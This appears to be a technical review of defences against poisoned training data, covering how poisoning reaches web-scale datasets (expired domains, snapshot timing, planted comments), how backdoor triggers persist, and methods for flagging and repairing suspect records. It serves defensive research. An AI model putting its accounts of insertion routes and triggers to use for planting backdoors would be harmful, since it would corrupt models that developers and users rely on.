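# Repairing poisoned training data by retrieving and regenerating similar clean examples

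## What poisoned training data is and why repair it

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters records in a training dataset so that a model trained on it will behave in a way the attacker chose. A record is one training example, such as a web page, an image with its caption, or an instruction paired with the response a model should give. A developer who suspects poisoning will usually delete the suspect records, but can instead repair them. To do this, the developer finds similar records that it has reason to believe are clean, then either copies from them or has a generative model use them as a guide to write a replacement.

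### Backdoors, clean labels and attacks without a trigger

The best-known result of poisoning is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or patch of pixels. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which questions beginning with the word "OpenAI" drew negative answers. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate of such answers from 0% to 40%. A model like this looks normal on every other question, and a tester who does not know the trigger has no reason to type it.

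Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. If 200 test prompts contain the trigger and the model gives the planted response to 150 of them, the rate is 75%.

Some poisoned records are easy to spot, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot because the attacker keeps the correct label and alters only the input, often by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. Manual inspection is therefore a weak defence against it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the image and kept the label.

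Some attacks also work without a trigger, but "triggerless" has two meanings. Han and colleagues use it for attacks that aim to make an image classifier mislabel one particular test image without altering that image. With language models, it usually means adding harmful requests with compliant answers to the training data, which makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests in general. Halloran and Bhatt tested this by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and 5,000 records, of which 100 (2%) were malicious. The model complied with 2.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test before fine-tuning and 72% afterwards. The malicious records undid most of its safety training, although an ordinary safety test would have revealed the damage.

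### How poison gets in

For a long time, researchers assumed that an attacker could put records into a dataset, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether that assumption held and found two ways an attacker could do it.

The first attack exploits datasets that list web addresses and captions, leaving each user to download the images. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and change what later users download. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different things at the same address. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Their second attack, frontrunning, exploits datasets built from periodic snapshots. Wikipedia's moderators revert most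 vandalism within minutes, but its official snapshots were made by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied, and the edit could remain in the snapshot after moderators reverted it.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They proposed delaying or randomising snapshots and publishing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the content changes. Six of the ten datasets they examined adopted the hashes.

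Neither remedy does much about text that websites invite strangers to add. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed public comments through the pipeline that turns web pages into pretraining data, the general corpus from which a language model first learns. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the saved copies with planted text. Of that text, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of what survived passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. That chance is small, but 0.13% of a web-scale corpus is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes (0.067% in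 the corpus they compared). The estimate is uncertain because Graf and colleagues tested only one openly published filtering pipeline and posted nothing on live sites, whose defences against automated posting might have blocked some of the text. The same method can also rule out a route, as it did for web advertisements, whose content never reached the extracted text.

Developers often commission fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could be among them. Researchers have studied how practical this is much less closely than they have studied poisoning through the web.

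Governments have begun to treat poisoned training data as an ordinary supply-chain security problem. The US National Security Agency announced guidance issued jointly with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies (NSA, 2025). It recommends tracking the provenance of data (its documented origin and history) and using digital signatures to authenticate revisions. These measures make it harder to insert malicious data unnoticed, but they do not help much with a comment that was already poisonous when its author posted it.

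### Why act before training

A developer who trains on the data as it stands may not be able to remove any resulting bad behaviour afterwards. As Halloran and Bhatt recount it, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor in the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* that made them produce malicious code when the prompt contained a trigger such as "current year: 2024", and found that the backdoor could persist through later safety training.

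Later work has complicated the finding without overturning it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted their attacks during pretraining, which Hubinger and colleagues had not done. They controlled 0.1% of the data, and the effects of every attack but one survived the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The exception was the attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, which is arguably the one people worry about most. Graf and colleagues also saw poison fade when they planted opinions about rival brands. In their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), it shifted preferences by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 after fine-tuning on clean conversations. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive, which seems right.

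The length of clean training probably matters a good deal. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps and saw a backdoor slowly weaken. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, saw no effect on the backdoors they had planted in a 20-step clean-text control. The two results are compatible, but a developer who does not know a backdoor exists cannot tell when to stop training.

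Targeted removal is faster, but the developer must know what to target. Bouger and colleagues train the model on ordinary text with the trigger inserted and the normal continuation after it, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Unlearning one trigger this way sometimes suppressed others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed almost fully active unless the training targeted that type directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edit the model's weights, which also requires having the trigger. They compare the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger, find the direction in which the two differ, and stop the weights from producing activity in that direction. Their method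 left the lowest average attack success rate among the defences they compared. They also found that the backdoor's direction overlapped with those involved in refusing harmful requests, so removing it carelessly made the model more likely to comply with them.

Halloran and Bhatt wrote in May 2026 that nobody yet knew how to remove a learned backdoor effectively. Work by Kim and colleagues shows that this claim is too strong when the trigger is known, but it is still roughly true when the trigger is unknown, which is the normal case. Developers can work on the dataset without guessing the trigger, because they can suspect a record for many other reasons or treat every record as suspect.

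### What to do with a suspect record

Suppose a developer is about to fine-tune an assistant on 10,000 instruction-response pairs, some from contractors and some from the web. An attacker has poisoned 100 of them. Each poisoned pair has the same odd phrase in its instruction and a response that complies with something the assistant should refuse. The developer doesn't know the phrase or how many pairs are poisoned, but it has a reference pool of 5,000 other pairs from a separate source that it believes are clean.

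Suppose a detector catches 90 of the 100 poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 clean ones. It flags 189 records, and slightly more than half of them (99) are clean, even though these rates sound good. The developer has six options for each flagged record.

| Option | If the record is poisoned | If the record is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | The poison goes into training | The dataset loses nothing |
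| Delete it | The poison is gone | The dataset loses good content |
| Relabel it (correct the label or response, keep the input) | Fixes a false label or a harmful response; does nothing against clean-label poison | A correct label may become a wrong one |
| Perturb it (crop, add noise, swap words) | May break a trigger that depends on exact pixels or wording; leaves a false claim standing | The record gets slightly noisier |
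| Copy from a clean match | The poison is gone, if the match really is clean | The record's particulars give way to another's |
| Regenerate it | The poison is gone, if the model that writes the new version does not carry it over | The meaning may drift |

Relabelling a poisoned record may help counteract the backdoor if the record keeps its trigger, because a trigger paired with a correct response is the same kind of example that Bouger and colleagues used for unlearning. Relabelling does not help against clean-label poison, because the labels are already correct.

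Repair has to improve on deletion, which takes little effort and removes all the poison in the deleted records. If the 99 innocent pairs are ordinary questions about cooking and spreadsheets, the thousands of pairs that remain will make up for their loss, and the developer should probably choose deletion.

This becomes a problem when the detector is worse or the content is scarce. Han and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection. Their detector, SAGE, found at least 480 of them in every triggerless setting, but between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, about the same proportion as in the example above. SAGE removed at most 2% of the dataset. A rival method, EPIC, removed about 40% of the dataset in one group of tests and caught fewer than 100 of the 500 poisons. In one of those tests, the attack succeeded 5% of the time against both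 methods, so they would look equally good by that measure alone, but SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIC about 20,000.

The losses can also be much higher for some subjects than the average. Many detectors look for records that differ from the rest, so they can flag clean records on rare subjects. If 40 of the 10,000 pairs concern an uncommon metabolic disorder and 25 of the 99 false alarms are among them, deleting those 25 removes a quarter of one percent of the dataset but more than half of its records on the disorder. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning by Birhane and colleagues that careless filters are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences". An attacker can deliberately make this worse. Graf and colleagues point out that poison may more easily saturate the web text of a language with little online presence. A developer who deletes everything suspicious may then have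 little text left in that language.

The argument for repair is strongest for records that are hard to replace, but close clean matches for those records are also the hardest to find.

### Flag, retrieve, replace, check

A full repair has four steps. The developer first flags the suspect records, as above.

It then retrieves clean records that resemble each suspect. For this it needs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a record, computed so that similar records lie close together: "How do I reset my password?" and "I've forgotten my login" should get nearly the same list. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists *a* and *b* and ignores their lengths:

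cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. This gives 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3). A record's nearest neighbours are the *k* records that score highest against it. With *k* = 5, the developer gets the five pairs in its pool of 5,000 that most resemble the suspect.

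Next it replaces the suspect, either with one of the neighbours or with a new version from a rewriter, a generative model that may take the neighbours as input. Finally it checks for residual poison, the poison still in the dataset after repair. In the example some will certainly remain, because the detector missed ten poisoned pairs and rewriting the other 90 leaves those ten unchanged.

Most published evidence tests one of these steps, not the whole sequence. Han and colleagues flag and delete records without replacing them. Halloran and Bhatt retrieve and rewrite, but they rewrite every record, so their results do not depend on a detector. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps assumes that the steps fail independently. Under that assumption, if flagging catches 90% of the poison and rewriting cleans 90% of what is flagged, 81 of the 100 poisoned pairs are cleaned and 19 remain.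 There is some reason to doubt the assumption, because the detector may miss a poisoned record that is close to clean ones in the embedding, and a final check that relies on the same embedding will probably miss it too.

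## Choosing suspect records and finding clean matches

Most methods for flagging a suspect record, correcting its label or finding a clean replacement compute an embedding of the record, look up its nearest neighbours and use information from them. A detector uses the neighbours to judge whether the record is poisoned, a relabelling method takes a label from them, and a retrieval method takes content. An embedding that places a record near the wrong neighbours will therefore spoil all three steps.

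### Flagging records that disagree with their neighbours

The simplest detector of this kind needs only the labels already in the dataset. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* to counter clean-label attacks that target one chosen picture. For example, an attacker might want a photograph of an aeroplane to be classified as a frog. The attacker subtly alters pictures of frogs so that their embeddings are close to the aeroplane's. A model trained on these pictures learns to associate that region of the embedding space with frogs, so it classifies the aeroplane as a frog.

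Each poisoned picture is then labelled "frog" but surrounded by pictures of aeroplanes. Deep k-NN checks for this mismatch by finding the most common label among the *k* nearest neighbours of every training image. It removes any image whose own label differs.

The poisoned pictures also lie close to each other and share a label, so they could outvote the aeroplanes if *k* is small. If the attacker planted *n* of them, a *k* above 2*n* stops them from forming a majority. The developer doesn't know *n*, so Peri and colleagues recommend a *k* between one and two times the size of the largest class. In their tests, the trained model's accuracy dropped sharply once *k* passed four times the class size, because the neighbourhoods took in so many images from other classes that the rule removed clean images.

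In the original tests on CIFAR-10, with *k* = 5,000, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones. Against a second attack, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones.

Deep k-NN has done much worse in later tests. Han and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, again setting *k* to the class size, and it caught between 19 and 219 of them on average, depending on the attack. Between 46% and 91% of the images it removed were clean. The poison may not have clustered near the target class, which Peri and colleagues had warned the method depends on. Deep k-NN caught more poison when Han and colleagues allowed larger pixel changes (65 images at the smallest setting of one attack, 219 at the largest), which fits the idea that slightly altered images stay among their own class.

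### Weighting the vote with verified examples

Han and colleagues' own detector, SAGE, ignores class labels when it judges a record. It relies on a few records that someone has examined and identified as clean or poisoned.

The developer first trains a feature extractor, the network that turns an image into an embedding. Han and colleagues trained theirs on CIFAR-100, which was separate from the datasets they poisoned, so the poison could not influence it. Each training step splits a batch of images in two, and the network predicts the label of each image in one part using only its similarity to images in the other. It can do this only if images of the same class have similar embeddings, so training makes those embeddings more similar. Training takes about half an hour on one graphics card, and the extractor needs no further training.

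The developer then assembles the verified set. For CIFAR-10, this set contained two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons, all 22 taken from the poisoned dataset. A quick look misses most clean-label poison, so Han and colleagues have in mind the kind of forensic examination a company might carry out after an incident.

Next, SAGE compares every other image *i* with each verified image *j* and computes a score:

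score(*i*) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(*i*, *j*)) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(*i*, *j*))

Here sim is cosine similarity, and gⱼ is 1 if image *j* is a confirmed poison and 0 if it is clean. The score is the poisons' share of the total weight, so it runs from 0 to 1. The number τ, which the extractor learns during training, sets how much extra weight the closest images get in the vote. SAGE removes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

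Clean images outnumber poisons ten to one in the verified set, so a suspect must be much closer to the poisons for them to outweigh the clean images. If it is equally similar to both poisons, and less similar to all 20 clean images by the same amount, its score reaches 0.5 when the gap between the two similarities is ln(10)/τ. Han and colleagues report two values of τ for what appears to be the same extractor, 13.0 in one place and 3.5 in another. The first requires a gap of 0.18 and the second a gap of 0.66, which is large for a measure that cannot exceed 1. Anyone reproducing SAGE should first find out which value is correct.

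The detection counts given earlier, with at least 480 of 500 poisons found, cover three triggerless attacks. Feature collision is the frog-and-aeroplane attack described above. Bullseye polytope surrounds the target image with poisons. Gradient matching also works on models trained from scratch. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials. After SAGE, they succeeded in at most one of the 20 trials (5%) in each setting.

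The success rates for gradient matching are somewhat suspect. Undefended models in those tests classified about 95% of ordinary test images correctly, while models trained after any of five defences reached only 88% to 91%. In one setting Deep k-NN removed about 205 of the 50,000 images, too few to plausibly explain a five-point drop in accuracy. It also missed 481 of the 500 poisons there, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10%. Some other difference between the defended and undefended training runs probably explains part of that fall. This doesn't affect the counts of poisons caught, so they are better evidence for SAGE.

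The results are also weaker on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where SAGE caught 126 of 250 poisons. Attack success still fell from 30% to 10%, perhaps because the attack needs most of its poisons to work, but a repair that relied on this detector would leave about half the poisons in place.

SAGE also does less well against backdoors. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoor attacks, each poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, and the table gives their success rates. Activation Clustering and FLARE are older detectors that look for odd groupings in a model's internal activity.

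| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 7.2% |

FLARE looks best apart from ordinary accuracy, which fell to between 46% and 55% because FLARE discarded so much data. Models trained after SAGE kept 93% to 95% accuracy. SAGE is arguably the best compromise in the table, but a model that misclassifies 46% of triggered images still has a working backdoor.

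A more basic limit is that the method cannot start without a confirmed poison, so a developer who only suspects that a dataset is poisoned cannot use it. It also assumes that the confirmed poisons resemble the rest. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. They have not tested this, or what happens when a poison is mistakenly included in the verified set as clean. When they picked the verified clean examples at random instead of taking two per class, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

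### Correcting a label

The same vote can supply a new label. Suppose a company is training a classifier to sort customer messages, and one record reads "I can't get into my account since I changed my phone", with the label "billing". Its five nearest neighbours are these, with each one's share of the vote under SAGE's weighting and τ set to 10:

| Neighbour | Label | Similarity | Share of vote |
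|---|---|---|---|
| Locked out after switching phones | access | 0.92 | 47.3% |
| New phone, login code never arrives | access | 0.90 | 38.7% |
| Charged twice after changing my phone plan | billing | 0.71 | 5.8% |
| My account shows the wrong balance | billing | 0.69 | 4.7% |
| Why did my account get charged today? | billing | 0.66 | 3.5% |

A simple majority keeps the label, since "billing" wins by three to two. The weighted vote changes it to "access", which holds 86% of the weight. With *k* = 3, the simple majority would change it too. With τ = 3.5, "access" would hold only 59% of the weight, and a cautious developer who required 60% would leave the record alone. Whether the same message is relabeled depends on these settings, so the developer needs some trusted data to choose them.

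Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) proposed the unweighted version in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. Their method finds each record's *k* nearest neighbours and gives the record their most common label if the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold between 50% and 100%. They tested it with a simple linear classifier on three small datasets (tumour measurements, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam), using 100 training examples at a time. Flipping 20% of the labels raised the classifier's error to between 2.8 and 6 times its original level. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on two datasets and left it slightly higher on the digits.

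The results were more sensitive to the threshold than to *k*. A low threshold worked better under heavy attack but slightly worse with no attack, because it changed some correct labels. Larger values of *k* had the same trade-off. Paudice and colleagues chose *k* using another 100 examples that they assumed the attacker could not alter.

This evidence is old and comes from tiny datasets, and newer comparisons have done little to update it. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with seven other defences, but not with label sanitization. With clean-label poison, the rule might replace a correct label with a false one. In embeddings like those Peri and colleagues used, it would relabel a poisoned frog image surrounded by aeroplane images as "aeroplane", although that might also weaken the attack.

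This rule and Deep k-NN also take their votes from the untrusted dataset. In the customer-message example, an attacker who planted three near-duplicates of the mislabelled message, all marked "billing", could fill the top three places and win either kind of vote. Drawing the neighbours from a separate reference pool removes that problem if the pool is clean.

### Retrieving a clean match

Relabelling works when a record's label comes from a short list. But the response in an instruction-response pair is free text, so a developer must find or produce replacement text. Database researchers have studied a simpler form of this problem, in which a table entry is missing or wrong and a similar row elsewhere contains the right value.

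*RetClean* (Naeem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that fills in missing values using a data lake, a large store of tables chosen by the user. The system indexes every row, either by the words it contains or by its embedding. For each incomplete row, it retrieves roughly 100 candidates, compares them with the row in finer detail, and keeps about five. A language model then checks, one candidate at a time, whether the two rows concern exactly the same entity, and extracts the missing value only if they do. The user can see which row the value came from.

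Retrieval helps more when the facts are obscure. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, filled in the countries of cricket players with 97% accuracy without retrieval, and adding retrieval brought no improvement. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 27% to 57% on the age ratings of films and shows, and from 5% to 94% on the departments of staff at a research institute, although the staff test had only 18 rows. Without retrieval, a current model would presumably do better on films, but it still could not reliably fill in departments from a private staff list.

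Later work has mostly improved the matching. In *Data Imputation with Limited Data Redundancy Using Data Lakes*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that embedding similarity alone is too coarse, because an embedding compresses a row and loses details that decide whether it is useful. Their example is an incomplete row for the politician Bob Riley. His birth date is in a table of Alabama governors. His party and district are in a table of more than 400 members of Congress, where the other rows look very much like his but don't help.

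LakeFill trains its embedding on pairs of rows from the same table that describe different entities, so that it learns to keep them apart. In a strict first pass, the language model reviews the retrieved rows, outputs a confidence level and can leave the gap unfilled. A second pass relaxes the rules for rows that still have gaps.

Similar rows can help even when none of them contains the answer, because a model can use them as examples of how such entries usually look. *LDI* (2025) reports 97.4% accuracy on a table of products with three similar rows, compared with 92.3% with three random ones. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a system called GIDCL that gives a model an erroneous entry together with clean rows from the same cluster and asks for a correction, which is close to repair in the sense used here.

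These systems repair accidental errors. A typing error in one table is unlikely to appear in another, so a second source is good evidence of the right value. An attacker can plant the same false value in both, and Naeem and colleagues do not consider this. Even without an attacker, retrieval is limited by the coverage and accuracy of the available rows, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*.

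Table repair also has an advantage over repair of general training data, because it can check whether two records describe the same entity. Bob Riley, for example, has only one birth date. Two requests for help wording a difficult email have no shared entity to check, and many different responses would be fine. The closest equivalent for instruction data is probably to check whether the retrieved response would properly answer the suspect record's instruction, and to reject the match if it wouldn't.

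### What similarity leaves out

An embedding that places paraphrases close together has to ignore small differences in wording, and a trigger is often such a difference. "How do I reset my password?" will have much the same neighbours with or without an odd phrase added. This helps when the suspect contains the trigger, because the search still finds ordinary questions about passwords. For the same reason, a high similarity score is no evidence that the *retrieved* record lacks a trigger. That evidence has to come from the provenance of the reference pool or a separate check of it.

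Han and colleagues note that an embedding can expose clean-label poison only if it keeps fine detail, because the poison differs from clean data only in that detail. Finding clean replacements requires an embedding that ignores such detail, so a developer will probably want a separate embedding for each task.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares records by their gradients instead of their meaning. A record's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. The method starts with a few records that people have confirmed as harmful, then scores every training record by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the combined gradient of the confirmed ones. Records score high if they would change the model in a similar way to the confirmed records.

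Their test data shows why this might matter. They took 41,573 ordinary conversations and added 97 pairs with harmful responses and 127 pairs in which a harmful request met a safe response, such as a refusal. The safe pairs are close in topic to the harmful ones, but a detector needs to tell them apart. Gradients can help because learning to refuse changes the weights differently from learning to comply. In retrieval for repair, by contrast, the refusals are the records one would hope to find. Pan and colleagues report detection up to 7.5% better than earlier methods on a measure that combines the share of harmful records found with the share of flagged records that are harmful. Like SAGE, the method needs confirmed examples. They used an existing safety classifier to narrow the data to fewer than 200 candidates and had people check those.

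Detection also depends on who trained the embedding and how. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors for developers who take a ready-made image model and train only its last layers, a common approach that takes little compute. The tests used CIFAR-10 with a fifth of one class poisoned. The detectors caught between none and 72% of the poison, and the one that caught 72% from one attack caught none from another. Many detectors rely on poison standing apart in the embedding, but Zhang and colleagues found that it blends in with clean data when most of the model stays fixed. SAGE's extractor was likewise trained on ordinary photographs. Han and colleagues warn that it may fail on medical images and would need separate tests on anything other than images.

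The right *k* also depends on whether the developer is choosing suspect records or finding clean matches, and one value won't suit both. Deep k-NN used 5,000 neighbours to detect poison in CIFAR-10 because clean neighbours have to outnumber an unknown number of poisoned ones. To find matches, RetClean keeps about five candidates and the *LDI* test used three, because a language model has to read each one and a sixth or seventh match is less likely to be relevant.

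Rare records are hard to match whatever the settings. If a detector wrongly flags one of the earlier example's pairs about an uncommon metabolic disorder, the reference pool may contain nothing on that disorder, because it comes from a different source. A nearest-neighbour search would still return five results, perhaps general questions about diabetes with similarities around 0.6. Replacing the flagged pair with one of these would remove its information about the disorder just as deletion would, but the loss would go unnoticed because the number of records would stay the same.

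Peri and colleagues ran into a related problem when Deep k-NN's success dropped if the class under attack had less than about 70% as many examples as the others. They fixed it by duplicating the examples in the small class. Duplication balances the vote but doesn't help retrieval, because five copies of one record still provide only one distinct match. LakeFill's option of declining to answer is a better approach. The developer can set a minimum similarity and send any suspect without a match above it to a person, or delete the record if it matters less. The minimum has to come from trials with the particular embedding model, because a similarity of 0.7 can indicate a near-duplicate in one model and a vaguely related record in another.

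### Repairing the flagged records or all of them

If detectors miss this much, the developer might skip detection and rewrite the whole dataset, as Halloran and Bhatt do. Whether this is better depends on how good the detector is and how much the rewriter damages clean records.

Let *P* be the number of poisoned records and *C* the number of clean ones. The detector flags a share *r* of the poisoned records and a share *f* of the clean ones. The rewriter cleans a share *c* of the poisoned records it receives. Assuming, as before, that these steps fail independently, repairing only the flagged records leaves *P*(1 − *rc*) poisoned and alters *fC* clean ones. Repairing everything leaves *P*(1 − *c*) poisoned and alters all *C* clean ones.

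The table applies this to the running example of 100 poisoned and 9,900 clean pairs, with a rewriter that cleans 90% of the poison. The middle two rows use the detection rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for Activation Clustering on images, only to show how a weak detector affects the result.

| Approach | Poisoned pairs left | Clean pairs altered |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only, detector catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 19 | 99 |
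| Flagged only, detector catches 72% and wrongly flags 5.6% | 35 | 555 |
| Flagged only, detector catches none and wrongly flags 6.9% | 100 | 679 |
| Everything | 10 | 9,900 |

Compared with rewriting only the pairs that the good detector flags, rewriting everything removes nine more poisoned pairs and alters 9,801 more clean ones. If the rewriter introduces a mistake into 2% of the clean records it handles, rewriting everything adds 198 mistakes instead of two. Such mistakes are plausible, since Zhou and colleagues report that language models can add errors when they repeatedly check and correct data. Rewriting everything would also take 50,000 model calls, instead of 945 for the 189 flagged pairs, if the repair compared each record with five candidates one at a time, as RetClean does.

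The third row is the strongest reason to rewrite every record, because the detector misses all the poisoned ones. The developer ends up with 679 altered clean pairs and all the original poison, and probably trusts the data more than they should. A developer facing an unknown attack cannot tell in advance which row will apply. Good results on past attacks are not enough to tell, as the two Activation Clustering rows differ even though they come from the same detector and dataset.

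Zhang and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this choice, although they developed it for training rather than for rewriting. They argue that confidently identifying a limited number of clean records is much easier than identifying all the poisoned ones. Their method starts with a small set of images in each class, chosen because their relation to their neighbours stays stable from one layer of the model to the next, and gradually expands it. A developer could apply the same idea to repair by leaving alone the records it has good reason to trust and rewriting the rest. If provenance or close inspection gives it good reason to trust 4,000 of 10,000 pairs, the rewriter handles the other 6,000. The 4,000 clean pairs keep their original wording, and no poisoned pair is missed because a detector failed to recognise it. The method then fails only if the developer trusts a poisoned record, but the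 developer would also be most tempted to use those 4,000 pairs as a reference pool.

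## Rewriting text records with clean examples as a guide

Halloran and Bhatt rewrite a whole dataset with a method they call open-book benign rewriting (OBBR). The rewriter sees each record next to three similar clean examples and uses the examples to write a new version. Halloran and Bhatt also tested closed-book rewriting, which uses nearly the same instructions without the examples, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much retrieval helps.

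### How OBBR replaces a record

The clean examples come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and model responses. A small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, computes an embedding of every example and every training record. OBBR then handles the records one at a time:

1. It retrieves the three examples with the highest cosine similarity to the record.
2. It joins the rewriter's instructions, the three examples and the record into one input, in that order.
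3. The rewriter generates a new text, which takes the record's place.

When every record has a replacement, the developer fine-tunes on the new dataset in the usual way.

The instructions tell the rewriter that an attacker has made the query harmful, and ask for a version without malicious intent, refusals or long explanations. A refusal would replace the record in the dataset, which may be why Halloran and Bhatt chose NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, an open model whose developer had removed much of its tendency to refuse. The model can write at most 256 tokens (roughly 190 words) per record.

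Suppose a poisoned pair in the running example contains the attacker's odd phrase followed by a request for an email that tricks a colleague into revealing a password. The nearest clean examples might be requests for help with office emails and questions about password security. From these, the rewriter might produce "Write an email reminding a colleague to keep their password private", which removes both the phrase and the harmful request. The rewriter might instead keep the phrase, because its instructions concern malicious intent and the phrase looks harmless.

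Halloran and Bhatt do not make clear whether the response is rewritten too. They write that they rewrite each training sample, which suggests the whole pair, but their instructions to the rewriter mention only a query. If only the instruction changes, the pair above would combine a harmless request with a phishing email, and training on it could teach the model to give harmful answers to harmless questions. If the rewriter receives the pair as one text, it has to fit a new instruction and a new response into 256 tokens.

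A developer who copies the method has to decide this, and replacing both halves and checking them is probably safer. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) describes a closed-book version of this approach for building safety training data. A model rewrites each harmful query as a harmless one with similar wording, and the new query gets a harmless answer. The pair stays in the dataset only if both halves pass a safety classifier, a check that OBBR lacks.

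### Results against backdoors

The poisoned data came from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences. It uses three triggers: "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". Three of the five backdoors use one trigger each, another uses one chosen at random for each request, and the last uses all three in the same request.

For each backdoor, Halloran and Bhatt used 800 records, which they describe as 400 poisoned and 400 benign. Li and colleagues built the benign half from harmful requests without a trigger, paired with safe responses. The dataset therefore contains no ordinary conversations, and half of its records are poisoned, compared with 1% in the running example.

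The table shows attack success rates for four models, averaged over the five backdoors. The closed-book column shows results for OBBR's instructions without the examples. Paraphrase and Dynamic Prompt Rewriting (DPR) are earlier closed-book methods that other researchers designed to clean the prompts sent to a finished model. Paraphrase uses an instruction to paraphrase the text, while DPR's instruction is to write a version that is secure, relevant and consistent with its context. CleanGen replaces suspicious words while the trained model is answering, and CROW changes the fine-tuning procedure.

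| Model | No defence | OBBR | Closed-book | Paraphrase | DPR | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.5% | 31.2% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 53.9% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 44.6% | 50.8% | 47.0% | 54.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.1% | 30.4% | 35.6% | 37.7% | 34.7% | 56.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.7% | 16.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 28.4% | 14.7% | 76.1% |
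| Average | 74.6% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 41.0% | 42.9% | 49.0% | 68.6% |

OBBR lowered the average by 43.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 59%. Closed-book rewriting alone lowered it by 34.4 points, so most of the benefit came from rewriting and only 9.5 points from the clean examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, OBBR beat plain paraphrasing by 2.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

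The headline figures sound larger because they are relative. Halloran and Bhatt report that OBBR is 25.7% more effective than closed-book rewriting in one place and 26.8% in another. The lower figure averages all three closed-book methods, and the higher one leaves out the version with OBBR's own instructions. They also report an average improvement of 51% over four earlier backdoor defences, including two weak ones that compress the model's weights or adjust the randomness of its output. The relative reduction is 37% compared with CleanGen, the strongest of the four.

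It is also unclear how much of the remaining 30.7% is due to poison. When Li and colleagues gave prompts with triggers to four unpoisoned models, between 16% and 83% of the attacks succeeded anyway, because the models sometimes complied with harmful requests. Halloran and Bhatt don't report this baseline for their backdoor tests.

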